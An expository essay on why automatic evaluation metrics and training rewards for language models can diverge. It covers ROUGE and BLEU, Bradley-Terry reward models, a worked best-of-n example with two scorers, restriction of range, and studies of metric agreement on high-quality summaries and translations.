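# Why a good evaluation metric and a good training reward need not coincide: ranking quality versus separating the best outputs

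## What a metric and a reward are each asked to do

Language models write far more summaries, translations and answers than people could grade, so developers rely on automatic scores of quality. Such a score is a function that takes a request and a reply and returns a number. It is called a metric when developers use it to compare texts or systems without changing them, for instance to see whether this month's model summarises better than last month's. A reward is a score that developers try to push as high as possible through training or selection, for instance by adjusting a model until its texts score higher.

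The same function can serve as both a metric and a reward, and in either role its scores should agree with human judgement. But the two roles involve different sets of comparisons, so a good metric may not make a good reward. A score can correctly rank texts of widely varying quality and still fail to tell the best of them apart. Someone comparing a poor system with a good one may never notice this failure, but someone training a model hard against the score probably will, because training increasingly depends on choosing between texts that all look good.

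### One score for summaries, two jobs

The ROUGE measures have been a standard way to score summaries automatically since *ROUGE* (2004) introduced them. They count the words and word sequences that a summary shares with human-written summaries of the same text.

Suppose a news agency is choosing between three summarisation programs. It runs each one on a thousand articles and averages the ROUGE scores. The agency only needs the three averages to be in the right order. ROUGE can misjudge hundreds of individual summaries without changing that order, so long as the errors affect all three programs alike. In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) wrote that their matching score for translation needs to agree with human judgement only on average over a test set. They gave the example of a system that produces the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" when all the human reference translations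 happen to read "economy of East Asia". BLEU marks the phrase down unfairly, but it scores every system the same way, so the unfairness cancels when systems are compared.

Now suppose the agency has picked a program and wants to improve it. The program writes several summaries of each article, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training compares only summaries of the same article by the same program, and the differences are often small. An unfair penalty on a good phrase no longer cancels out, so the program learns to avoid the phrase. Once training has eliminated garbled and off-topic summaries, a score's ability to detect them helps keep them from returning but doesn't help choose among the good summaries that remain.

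Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* that a good metric should correctly rank summaries of different quality levels, while a good reward concentrates more on separating the best summaries from the mediocre and bad ones. Crowd workers had rated five summaries of each of 500 news articles, and the researchers counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. When they used ROUGE-1, the variant that counts single words, to pick out good summaries, only 39% of the picks were good by the human ratings, and the picks included only 43% of all the good summaries. None of the twelve metrics they tried reached 50% on either measure, although ROUGE scores averaged over many summaries rank whole systems reliably. Noise in the crowd ratings lowers any score's agreement with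 them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a reward that the team learned from such ratings reached 56% and 61% on held-out data.

Metrics sometimes have to make fine distinctions too. Papineni and colleagues wanted BLEU to separate two human translators of differing skill, so that it would stay useful as machines approached human quality. The native English speaker did score higher than the non-native speaker, 0.257 to 0.193. But those scores were computed over 500 sentences, while a reward has to score each text on its own.

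### The terms and the formulas

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. This distribution is its policy, written π(y | x) for output y and prompt x. True quality, r*(x, y), is what a score should measure. For a summary, it might be how faithfully the text conveys the article to someone who reads nothing else. True quality is hard to observe, so experimenters often substitute a stronger model's score and call it the gold or ground truth reward. Any score used in place of true quality, such as ROUGE, is a proxy.

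A reward model is another. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, and its training data are human preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better. To turn such choices into scores, researchers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that judges' choices reflect those strengths with some noise:

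P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, presents this as the canonical way to build a reward model.

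The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Two poor summaries one point apart therefore count as much as two excellent ones one point apart, and the procedure gives no extra weight to the best summaries. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), there is a related mismatch between fitting the reward function to comparisons and then using it to train an agent, which may lead to worse policies.

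Researchers mostly grade a finished reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of output pairs it orders correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) counts a pair as correct when r(x, y) − r(x, y′) has the same sign as the difference in ground truth reward, and defines accuracy as the average over some distribution of pairs. Guessing gives 50%. The choice of distribution matters because, during training, the reward model scores only on-policy outputs, meaning those the current policy produces. If the pairs in a benchmark look very different from those outputs, the benchmark accuracy may mislead.

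Rank correlation similarly measures how well the proxy orders a longer list of outputs. It is the correlation between the outputs' ranks by the proxy and their ranks by true quality. The usual version, Spearman's ρ, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Like pairwise accuracy, it averages over the whole list.

In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs for one prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so only the quality of that output matters. A larger n increases optimisation pressure, the push towards high proxy scores, without changing the policy. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tests reward models by both rank correlation and best-of-n.

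Policy-gradient training changes the policy. The model writes outputs, the reward scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so. Then the cycle repeats. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy π₀, so that training aims to

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence in the last term is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over outputs drawn from π. It is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those that the reward model saw in its own training. The best possible policy under this objective, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Chasing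 the Tail*, has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

At β = 1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an output's odds relative to another output by about 2.7. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by about 55. A small β therefore means high optimisation pressure, and the KL divergence from the starting policy measures how much of that pressure training has applied.

### Two fields that build the same thing

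BLEU and ROUGE were designed only as metrics. Papineni and colleagues wanted an inexpensive substitute for human judges because developers were changing their translation systems daily, while a human evaluation could take weeks or months. The metrics became rewards because developers trained text generators to predict the next word in human-written text, but then judged them by BLEU or ROUGE. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) removed this inconsistency by training directly on BLEU and ROUGE-2 with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm. The researchers chose those scores because they used them at test time, and noted that any other metric would do as well. Others applied the idea to captioning and summarisation, with mixed results. Metrics are still used this way, and *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues,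 2024) describes translation metrics that rerank candidate translations and supply training signals.

Reward models came instead from work on agents in games and simulated robotics, where there was no reference text to compare with. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one, and the researchers fitted a reward function to those choices with the Bradley-Terry model. Stiennon and colleagues then applied the method to summaries, using a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, and later chat models used it too.

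Two groups of researchers now build functions that read a text and return a judgement of its quality. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that both groups are working on the same task but hardly read each other's work. Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field each year, and sorted the cited papers by words such as "metric" or "reward" in the title or abstract. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other reward-model work. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, but the pattern held in every year and also appeared in the venues of the cited papers.

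Gehrmann also ran CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. It beat much larger language models on English-to-Chinese translation, by 86% to 80%, and came within a point of the best on English-to-German. It did clearly worse than the best on both directions into English. These results show that builders of reward models ignore useful tools, but not that metrics work better than reward models.

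Even so, Gehrmann advises the fields to share methods but not to merge, because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and because of the risk that a few benchmarks would determine what everyone optimises. Böhm and colleagues gave a different reason, which concerns the outputs a score must tell apart and would apply even if nobody used one score for both purposes. The two accounts also differ on whether metrics or rewards are broader, so breadth is a poor guide to what separates the roles. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues expected a metric to work across many kinds of summary and a reward to serve a single task, whereas in 2025 Gehrmann described metrics as the specialised tools and reward models as the broad ones.

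An earlier paper, *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), calls the general problem "objective mismatch", a term borrowed from model-based reinforcement learning. There an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and then plans with those predictions, but the most accurate predictor need not lead to the best plans. A similar mismatch can arise in training from human feedback, where the reward model learns to match preference data, the policy learns to earn reward, and developers evaluate the result with separate tests. Lambert and Calandra point out that people assume a higher reward score will mean better results on those tests, but nobody has proved it. Their framing covers every way these parts can disagree, without specifying the level of output quality at which the disagreement does harm.

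### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that good metrics and good rewards differ has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that for some pairs of scores, one is the better metric and the other the better reward. A single clear case is enough to establish it. Such cases can arise because pairwise accuracy and rank correlation average over all the comparisons in a test set. Comparisons between two excellent outputs may be a small part of that set, so a score can do well on average even if it separates the best outputs poorly. Böhm and colleagues defended something close to the weak form, since they wrote about where a reward should focus more, not where it should focus exclusively.

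The strong form of the claim is that only the top outputs matter, meaning those of highest true quality that the policy can produce for a given prompt. For a weak model, these may be no better than decent summaries. Zhang and colleagues argue for this claim from the KL-penalised objective. They conclude that errors about the best outputs are the main source of overoptimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall. They also conclude that ranking the best outputs correctly is enough for a reward to guide training well, which goes much further than Böhm and colleagues did. If this is right, a reward could misrank all the mediocre outputs and still produce a nearly optimal model.

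Evidence for the weak form need not support the strong one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes ranking accuracy for treating all misrankings as equal, when different errors affect training differently and some do no harm. This criticism fits the weak form, but it does not imply that the harmful errors occur among the best outputs. Moreover, the derivation behind the strong form describes the policy that training would reach at its optimum. A model that starts out writing mediocre summaries almost never produces an excellent one early in training, so a reward that is accurate only about excellent summaries gives it very little to learn from.

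## A worked example: the better ranker picks the worse output

An example with ten outputs is enough to prove the weak form of the claim. Suppose a language model can write ten summaries of an article, one at each true quality level from 1 to 10. A developer wants to use best-of-n sampling and has two automatic scorers to choose from.

Scorer A puts the summaries in the right order except at the very top, where it reverses the best three. From its lowest score to its highest, the true qualities run

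1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10, 9, 8

Scorer B puts the best three above all the others and in the right order, but it reverses the remaining seven:

7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 9, 10

Ten summaries form 45 pairs. A misorders only the three pairs among the best three summaries, so its pairwise accuracy is 42/45, or 93.3%. B misorders all 21 pairs among the bottom seven, so its accuracy is 24/45, or 53.3%, barely better than guessing. Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A also scores far higher on this measure, with 0.87 to B's 0.07.

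### What best-of-n returns under each scorer

Now the developer draws n of the ten summaries at random, without repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 5 there are 252 possible draws. A's highest-scoring summary has quality 8, and it wins whenever it is in the draw, which happens in 126 of the 252 cases. The summary in second place has quality 9. It wins when it is in the draw and the first is not, so the other four must come from the eight summaries below it, and there are 70 ways to choose them. Continuing down the order gives 35, 15, 5 and 1. The average quality of the pick under A is therefore

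(126 × 8 + 70 × 9 + 35 × 10 + 15 × 7 + 5 × 6 + 1 × 5) / 252 = 2128 / 252 = 8.44

For B the counts are the same, but the qualities attached to them differ:

(126 × 10 + 70 × 9 + 35 × 8 + 15 × 1 + 5 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 252 = 2198 / 252 = 8.72

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If rank 1 is the lowest score and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the pick has rank j with probability C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(10, n). *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) uses these probabilities as weights on one scored batch of real samples to estimate the best reward that a smaller number of samples would yield.

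The table gives the average quality of the pick for several values of n, with a perfect scorer for comparison. The last two columns show how often each scorer fails to pick the best summary in the draw.

| n | Perfect scorer | Scorer A | Scorer B | A misses the best | B misses the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7.33 | 7.24 | 6.09 | 6.7% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 8.25 | 8.00 | 7.08 | 18.3% | 29.2% |
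| 4 | 8.80 | 8.33 | 8.00 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 9.17 | 8.44 | 8.72 | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 9.43 | 8.43 | 9.24 | 66.7% | 3.3% |
| 8 | 9.78 | 8.22 | 9.78 | 93.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 100% | 0% |

B overtakes A between n = 4 and n = 5. A fails to pick the best summary in the draw only when the draw contains at least two of the best three summaries, which is rare in small draws and common in large ones. B fails only when the draw contains none of those three, which is impossible from n = 8. At n = 4, B already picks the best summary in the draw more often than A does, but its average is still lower because when it misses, it returns the worst summary in the draw and loses 4.8 points on average. A loses an average of 1.4 points when it misses.

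Which scorer is better for selection depends on the optimisation pressure, here the number of samples per prompt. A developer who can draw only two or three samples should use A, and one who can draw ten should use B. Neither pairwise accuracy nor tau measures the effect of this pressure.

### Why A's result rises and then falls

Under A, average true quality peaks at 8.44 when n = 5, then declines to 8.00 at n = 10. If A's scores are the ranks 1 to 10, the average score of its pick keeps rising over the same range, from 9.17 to 10, so a developer watching only A's scores would see steady improvement.

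An extra draw changes the pick only if the new summary outscores the current one. We can break each such replacement into single steps up A's order. The steps from quality 1 up to quality 10 raise true quality, and the last two, from 10 to 9 and from 9 to 8, lower it. With a fifth draw, the rising steps add 0.32 on average and the falling steps take away 0.21. With a sixth, the rising steps add only 0.17, because the pick is usually near the top of A's order already, and the falling steps take away 0.19.

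Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of best-of-n quality against n cannot have more turns than the list of true qualities sorted by score. A's list turns once, at 10, so its curve can have at most one peak. B's list also turns once, at 1, but its curve rises throughout, which is possible because the result only limits the maximum number of turns.

The exact crossing point depends on the details of the set-up. A real model can write the same summary twice. If each draw is equally likely to produce any of the ten, regardless of earlier draws, B overtakes A between n = 5 and n = 6, and A's peak moves to n = 8. B's reversal of the bottom seven is also stranger than anything a developer is likely to meet. A more plausible scorer would give those seven the same low score and pick among them at random. It would average 8.40 at n = 4 and so overtake A one step earlier. Its pairwise accuracy would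 still be 53.3% if ties count as errors, as they do under the definition in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

### A perfect ranking cannot lose

The example needs a scorer that makes mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n, for any policy and any n. If the reward model orders every pair in a set of candidates correctly, its highest-scoring candidate is also the one with the highest true quality, so no other scorer can pick a better one. Since this holds for every set, it also holds on average. The proof covers only selection. Policy-gradient training also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

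How close a nearly perfect ranking comes to optimal selection depends on n. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected output beats a random output from the same model. They show that the loss from a scorer's errors is at most about n times its pairwise error rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, because best-of-n can make no output more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. A's highest-scoring summary reaches this limit exactly, with probability 1/10 at n = 1, 5/10 at n = 5 and 1 at n = 10. Sriraman and Block also prove that in the worst case no other way of choosing among samples does much better.

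This bounds the loss that errors could cause, and the actual loss can be far lower. B misorders 47% of pairs but loses nothing from n = 8 onwards. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error rate does not limit the loss in this way when success means average quality instead of win rate, because the error rate ignores how much better one output is than another. If the best summary were worth 100 instead of 10, A's accuracy would still be 93.3%, but at n = 10 it would lose 92 points instead of 2.

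### What an average over pairs conceals

Pairwise accuracy and tau count errors without recording where they occur. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, noticed this problem long before reward models existed. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) compares two rankings of eight search systems that both have a tau of 0.64, although one scrambles the best four systems and the other scrambles the worst four.

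The same thing happened in real data from TREC 8, a round of a long-running retrieval competition. An evaluation method that used far fewer human judgements of documents ranked all the competing systems with a tau of 0.73 against the full evaluation. Tau was 0.96 among the ten worst systems but −0.38 among the ten best, so the method put more pairs of these top systems in the wrong order than in the right one. The overall tau was therefore a very misleading guide to how well the method could find the best system.

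The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes a similar point about classifiers. The area under a classifier's ROC curve (AUC), a standard summary of its performance, equals the chance that it scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. The book shows two classifiers with the same AUC. With false alarms limited to at most 10% of negative cases, one detects 80% of the positives and the other only 50%.

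As the set of outputs grows, errors among the best few have less effect on average accuracy. Suppose a scorer orders a thousand outputs perfectly except that it reverses the best ten. It misorders 45 of 499,500 pairs, so its accuracy is 99.99%. Yet when it picks the highest-scoring of n = 64 random outputs, nearly half of its picks come from those ten. The harm depends on how much the ten differ in true quality, which accuracy doesn't measure either.

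One remedy is to weight errors near the top more heavily. Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a coefficient that checks each item only against the items ranked above it. It gives A 0.56 and B 0.33, which shrinks the gap from 0.80 to 0.23, but A still scores higher. Another remedy is the definition of ranking accuracy in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which gives credit only when the best output in a set outscores all the others. On the full set of ten, B passes this test and A fails. On sets of two or three, A does better. On sets of four, B has the higher ranking accuracy, although A still returns better summaries on average. Since the better scorer changes with n, no single number that doesn't depend on n can be right for every developer.

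### How often real scorers resemble A

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that best-of-n with real reward models often levels off or gets worse as n grows. That alone does not show that the reward models, like A, rank well overall but fail at the top. Gui and colleagues tested for failure at the top directly. For 13 reward models on each of five tasks with checkable answers, they checked whether the top eighth of answers by score were correct less often than answers overall. This happened in only six of the 65 combinations, all of them in code generation. In one of the six, average correctness peaked at n = 2 and then fell.

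Low ranking accuracy also predicted where a limit on n would improve results on held-out data. Its AUC was 0.972, compared with 0.983 for the measure of quality at the top, a difference well within the margin of error. In these data, the reward models that failed at the top were mostly poor rankers in general, so a developer who avoided poor rankers would have avoided most of these failures.

This is good evidence that scorers like A are uncommon at moderate n. The evidence is weaker for large n, because each prompt had only 32 answers, too few to reveal a fault confined to the top 1%. Gui and colleagues also produced failures in simulation, without arranging the ranking by hand, by giving a scorer random errors that were largest on the poorest outputs. A few bad outputs then received extremely high scores, and best-of-n quality fell at large n, in one case despite a ranking accuracy of 82.8%.

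### Where the scorer that finds the winner fails

B would be a terrible metric for many purposes. Suppose a team is comparing two early systems, one that writes summaries of quality 1 to 3 and another that writes summaries of quality 5 to 7. If each scorer's scores are its ranks, A gives the systems average scores of 2 and 6, which is the right order, while B gives them 6 and 2. A team that relied on B would discard the better system, and collecting more summaries would make it more confident in that mistake. B becomes useful only when at least one of the team's systems can produce summaries of quality 8 or more.

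In some evaluations, the bottom of the list matters most. Yilmaz and colleagues mention methods that predict which search queries a system will handle badly, where the main goal is to identify the hardest queries. A scorer with B's pattern of errors would fail on exactly those queries, while A's errors among the best three would hardly matter.

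## Why agreement falls when only good outputs are compared

A metric often agrees well with human judges on a mixed set of outputs but poorly on the good ones alone. Agreement falls in any group with a narrow range of quality, even if the metric is equally precise at every level. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the metric's errors are concentrated among the best outputs, as scorer A's were, until we know how much of it comes from the narrower range.

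### Restriction of range

A kitchen scale with random errors of about 20 grams will always rank a melon as heavier than an apple, but it will often put two apples in the wrong order. The errors are the same size in both cases, but two apples differ less in weight than a melon and an apple do.

Statisticians call this effect restriction of range, and a simple model shows how large it is. Suppose that true quality q and the metric's score s follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, each on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

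s = r·q + error

where the error is unrelated to quality and has variance 1 − r². Now keep only the outputs within some band of true quality, which shrinks the standard deviation of q from 1 to u. The part of the score that comes from quality now has variance r²u², but the error variance is still 1 − r². The correlation among the remaining outputs is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The table shows the result for two scorers, one with an overall correlation of 0.8 and one with 0.7.

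| Outputs compared | u | r = 0.8 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Top hundredth | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Middle tenth | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.8 across all outputs falls to 0.48 in the top tenth and 0.38 in the top hundredth, although the scorer's errors are no larger there. The correlation would also be 0.48 in the bottom tenth. Agreement is worst in the middle, because the middle tenth of a normal distribution spans a much narrower range than the top tenth.

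Widening the range raises agreement. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and LLM judges (language models asked to grade texts) rated the same 300 samples of model behaviour. The researchers had drawn the samples from the low, middle and high thirds of the judges' scores, and they warn that this wide spread inflates the agreement between people and judges.

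### When the better metric is also the better reward

In the same model, restriction of range has no effect on selection. Outputs with score s have an average true quality of r·s, so the best-of-n pick averages r times the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For n = 16 that maximum is 1.77, so selecting with a scorer with r = 0.8 gives an average gain of 1.41 standard deviations over a random output, and r = 0.7 gives 1.24. For n = 100 the gains are 2.01 and 1.76.

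At any given n, each scorer's gain is r times the same maximum, so the scorer with the higher overall correlation is always the better selector. Unlike scorers A and B, two scorers in this model never change places as n grows, and a developer can correctly choose a reward by its overall correlation. A lower correlation at the top is not by itself a defect, since the scorer with r = 0.8 has a correlation of only 0.38 in the top 1% but still achieves 80% of a perfect scorer's gain.

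*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains the same situation geometrically. A scatter plot of two correlated quantities forms a rough ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp corner, so its rightmost point is not its highest point. This is why the tallest basketball players are not the best, even though height helps. In Lewis's toy model, intelligence and conscientiousness contribute equally and independently to wealth. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are three above. Some of those 500 will also be extremely conscientious, and the richest of them will probably be richer than anyone in the group of ten.

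By the same logic, the output with the highest score is usually not the best one. With a correlation of 0.8 between score and quality and 100 outputs to choose from, the top-scoring output averages 2.01 standard deviations above the mean in quality, while the best output averages 2.51. But *Why the tails come apart* also points out that the top-scoring option is still the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better.

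This assumes that a scorer's errors are equally large at every level of quality and rarely extreme. If errors concentrate among the best outputs, as scorer A's do, or are occasionally very large, the scorer with the higher overall correlation can be worse at separating the best outputs. Studies of real metrics therefore need to show more than a drop in agreement to establish that this happens.

### The dispute over high-scoring summaries

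Researchers had been validating summarisation metrics on human ratings from two competitions, TAC 2008 and TAC 2009, but newer systems wrote better summaries than most of the rated ones. These better summaries had no human ratings, so *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range* (Peyrard, 2019) compared five metrics with each other. If the metrics disagree about which good summaries are best, some of them must be wrong.

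A genetic algorithm produced the summaries by optimising each metric in turn. This yielded about 1,763 summaries per topic, ranging from random to nearly the best possible. Peyrard then kept those that beat a standard baseline system on at least one metric, about 102 per topic. On the competition summaries, Kendall's tau between pairs of metrics ranged from 0.46 to 0.89. On the high-scoring summaries, it ranged from −0.27 to 0.28 and was negative for six of the ten pairs.

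Peyrard considered restriction of range as an explanation for the lower agreement but rejected it, because the high-scoring summaries covered 38% of the full range of scores, about as much as the 35% covered by the competition summaries.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment with six metrics and reached a different conclusion. They divided each document's range of scores into three equally wide bands and measured agreement within each. For example, the tau between ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, was 0.57 over the full range but 0.09 in the bottom band, 0.21 in the middle and 0.29 at the top. On the TAC data, all 15 pairs of metrics agreed more in the top band than in the bottom one. On a second dataset of news articles, seven pairs agreed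 more at the top and eight agreed less. Bhandari and colleagues concluded that agreement depends on the width of the score range and hardly at all on the level of quality.

Bhandari and colleagues re-examined another of Peyrard's tests. For each summary, Peyrard took the summaries that beat it on at least one metric and calculated what share of them beat it on every metric. This share was lower for better summaries, which seemed to show that metrics disagree more about them. But when Bhandari and colleagues replaced the metric scores with random numbers, the share fell in the same way, so the test can't show whether real metrics disagree more about better summaries.

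Their reply does not explain why the metrics agreed so well about the competition summaries, even though these covered only 35% of the range. One reason may be that the formula depends on the standard deviation of quality, not on the distance between the extremes.

Another likely reason is how both teams chose their summaries. A reader of Lewis's essay commented that if you cut off the top right corner of a scatter plot, the points in that corner can show a negative correlation (Berkson's paradox). Another reader added that a box-shaped cut can do the same. Peyrard kept summaries that beat the baseline on at least one metric, which is a box-shaped cut because it removes those that score low on everything. If two jointly normal scores have a correlation of 0.8, keeping the 7% of outputs that pass a cutoff on either score leaves a correlation close to zero, while keeping the top 7% on one score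 leaves 0.46. Bhandari and colleagues sorted summaries by their average over all metrics, which makes a diagonal cut and also lowers the correlations. The competition summaries came from real systems, and nobody had selected them by metric score.

Peyrard was right that agreement on average summaries does not show which metric to trust on good ones. But the low correlations don't show that metrics get worse as summaries get better. Testing that requires human ratings of good summaries, and both papers call for more human judgements.

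### Translation metrics at the extremes of quality

Translation researchers already had such ratings. Fomicheva and Specia (2019), in *Taking MT Evaluation Metrics to Extremes*, used 3,360 machine translations into English, each with an average rating from up to 15 people. All 20 metrics they tested correlated more strongly with human ratings in the better half of the translations than in the worse half. BLEU's correlation was 0.46 in the better half and 0.16 in the worse half. Many in the field had assumed the opposite, because a good translation can differ in wording from the human reference.

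They also split the data into quarters and noted that restricting the range lowers the correlation in every quarter. Meteor, a metric that credits synonyms and paraphrases, had an overall correlation of 0.57. Under the normal model, the formula predicts that narrowing the range would by itself reduce this to roughly 0.32 in the worst and best quarters and 0.13 in the two middle ones. The actual correlations, from the worst quarter to the best, were 0.20, 0.15, 0.16 and 0.51. The last figure drops to 0.35 without the translations that match the reference word for word, which are bound to get the top score. So Meteor did about as well as the model predicts in all but the worst quarter, where its correlation was lower than predicted.

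Metrics agree less with people on bad translations because these share few words with the reference, which leaves few matches to score. Fomicheva and Specia give two examples translated from Turkish. One system wrote "And Washington also angry", which has the right words but not the grammar that connects them. Another left several words in Turkish and produced a sentence that made no sense. People rated the second much lower, but BLEU gave them almost equal scores of 0.07 and 0.05. Human judges were also less consistent about poor translations, which lowers the correlation for every metric.

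LLM judges can show the same pattern. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), judges scored 64 support conversations and agreed best with the participants' own ratings in the upper half of the scale. Each band contained few conversations, so this is only weak support.

Comparisons of whole systems have far fewer data points than the comparisons of individual texts discussed so far, so a single outlier can distort the correlation. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-analysed results from the 2019 round of WMT, an annual machine translation conference that tests both systems and metrics. For English to German there were 22 systems, two of them far worse than the rest. Almost any metric gives such systems low scores, which raises its correlation with human ratings. Without the two outliers, BLEU's correlation fell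 from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation of YiSi-2, a metric that needs no reference translation, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, so its scores were no use for ranking the other 20 systems.

Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. YiSi-2 gave a very high score to one poor English-to-Russian system, which pulled the metric's correlation down to −0.77. Without that system, the correlation was 0.13.

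The organisers of the 2019 round reported that correlations often fell when only the best few systems were compared. Mathur and colleagues checked this with groups of equal size, moving a window of four or eight systems from the worst to the best. They found no consistent trend with quality. The correlations in small groups were mostly noise. For German to English, BLEU's correlation was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups share three systems.

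### Metrics for strong systems

Since then, systems have improved so much that many ordinary outputs now fall in what used to be the top range. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had specialists grade 60 translations that three language models made of texts by the ancient Greek physician Galen. Half came from an expository work, where grades averaged 95.2 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 4.8. The other half came from a book of drug recipes, where a few disastrous translations raised the standard deviation to 26.2. Seven automatic metrics correlated moderately with the specialists' grades where quality varied widely, but none distinguished among the good translations.

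The narrow range of grades could explain this result. Over all 60 translations, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.75 with the grades, which had a standard deviation of about 20. On the expository work the standard deviation was only 4.8, which lowers the expected correlation to about 0.26. Reliably distinguishing 0.26 from zero takes more than a hundred translations, and there were only 30. The worst translations also inflate the overall correlation. BERTScore's rank correlation, which limits the influence of extreme grades, was only 0.43.

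Other results don't fit the normal model as well. Agrawal and colleagues measured rank correlations among English-to-German translations of the same source sentence. COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, and GEMBA-MQM, which has GPT-4 list a translation's errors, both had a correlation of 0.46 across translations of all qualities. Among translations without major errors, COMET's correlation fell to 0.20 and GEMBA-MQM's to 0.37. Under the normal model, two scorers with the same overall correlation also have the same correlation within every quality band. Here, the overall correlations didn't predict which metric would do better among good translations.

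A metric's performance also depends on whether it scores whole systems or individual passages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models did well at scoring whole systems, but that older metrics with access to a reference translation beat them at scoring individual passages, which is what a reward has to do. Even so, the standard test of a metric has changed little. The score-prediction task at WMT (2026) still ranks metrics by their correlation with human scores, for passages and for whole test sets.

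### Telling the causes apart

A narrow range, a ceiling on the scores and true misordering can all produce weak agreement on the top outputs, but each looks different in the data.

If agreement falls because the good outputs span a narrow range of quality, then on a plot of metric scores against human ratings they follow the same slope as the other outputs, with the same scatter. The correlation drops by about as much as the formula predicts, and by a similar amount in equally narrow ranges at other quality levels. Best-of-n selection keeps improving as n grows.

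When a scale has a ceiling, many outputs share the maximum score. If the metric has a ceiling, best-of-n picks at random among the outputs with the top score, so true quality levels off at large n but doesn't fall. Human ratings can have a ceiling too, and then even a perfect metric would seem to fail. *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found little or no correlation between common metrics and human ratings of summaries written by four language models. But the models' average fluency ratings all lay between 4.68 and 4.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, so there was almost no difference in fluency between the models for a metric to predict. In the translation datasets that Agrawal and colleagues used, annotators found no errors in between 19% and 63% of translations. COMET will usually give two flawless translations different scores, while a metric that counts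 errors can give them the same score, which may explain part of GEMBA-MQM's advantage.

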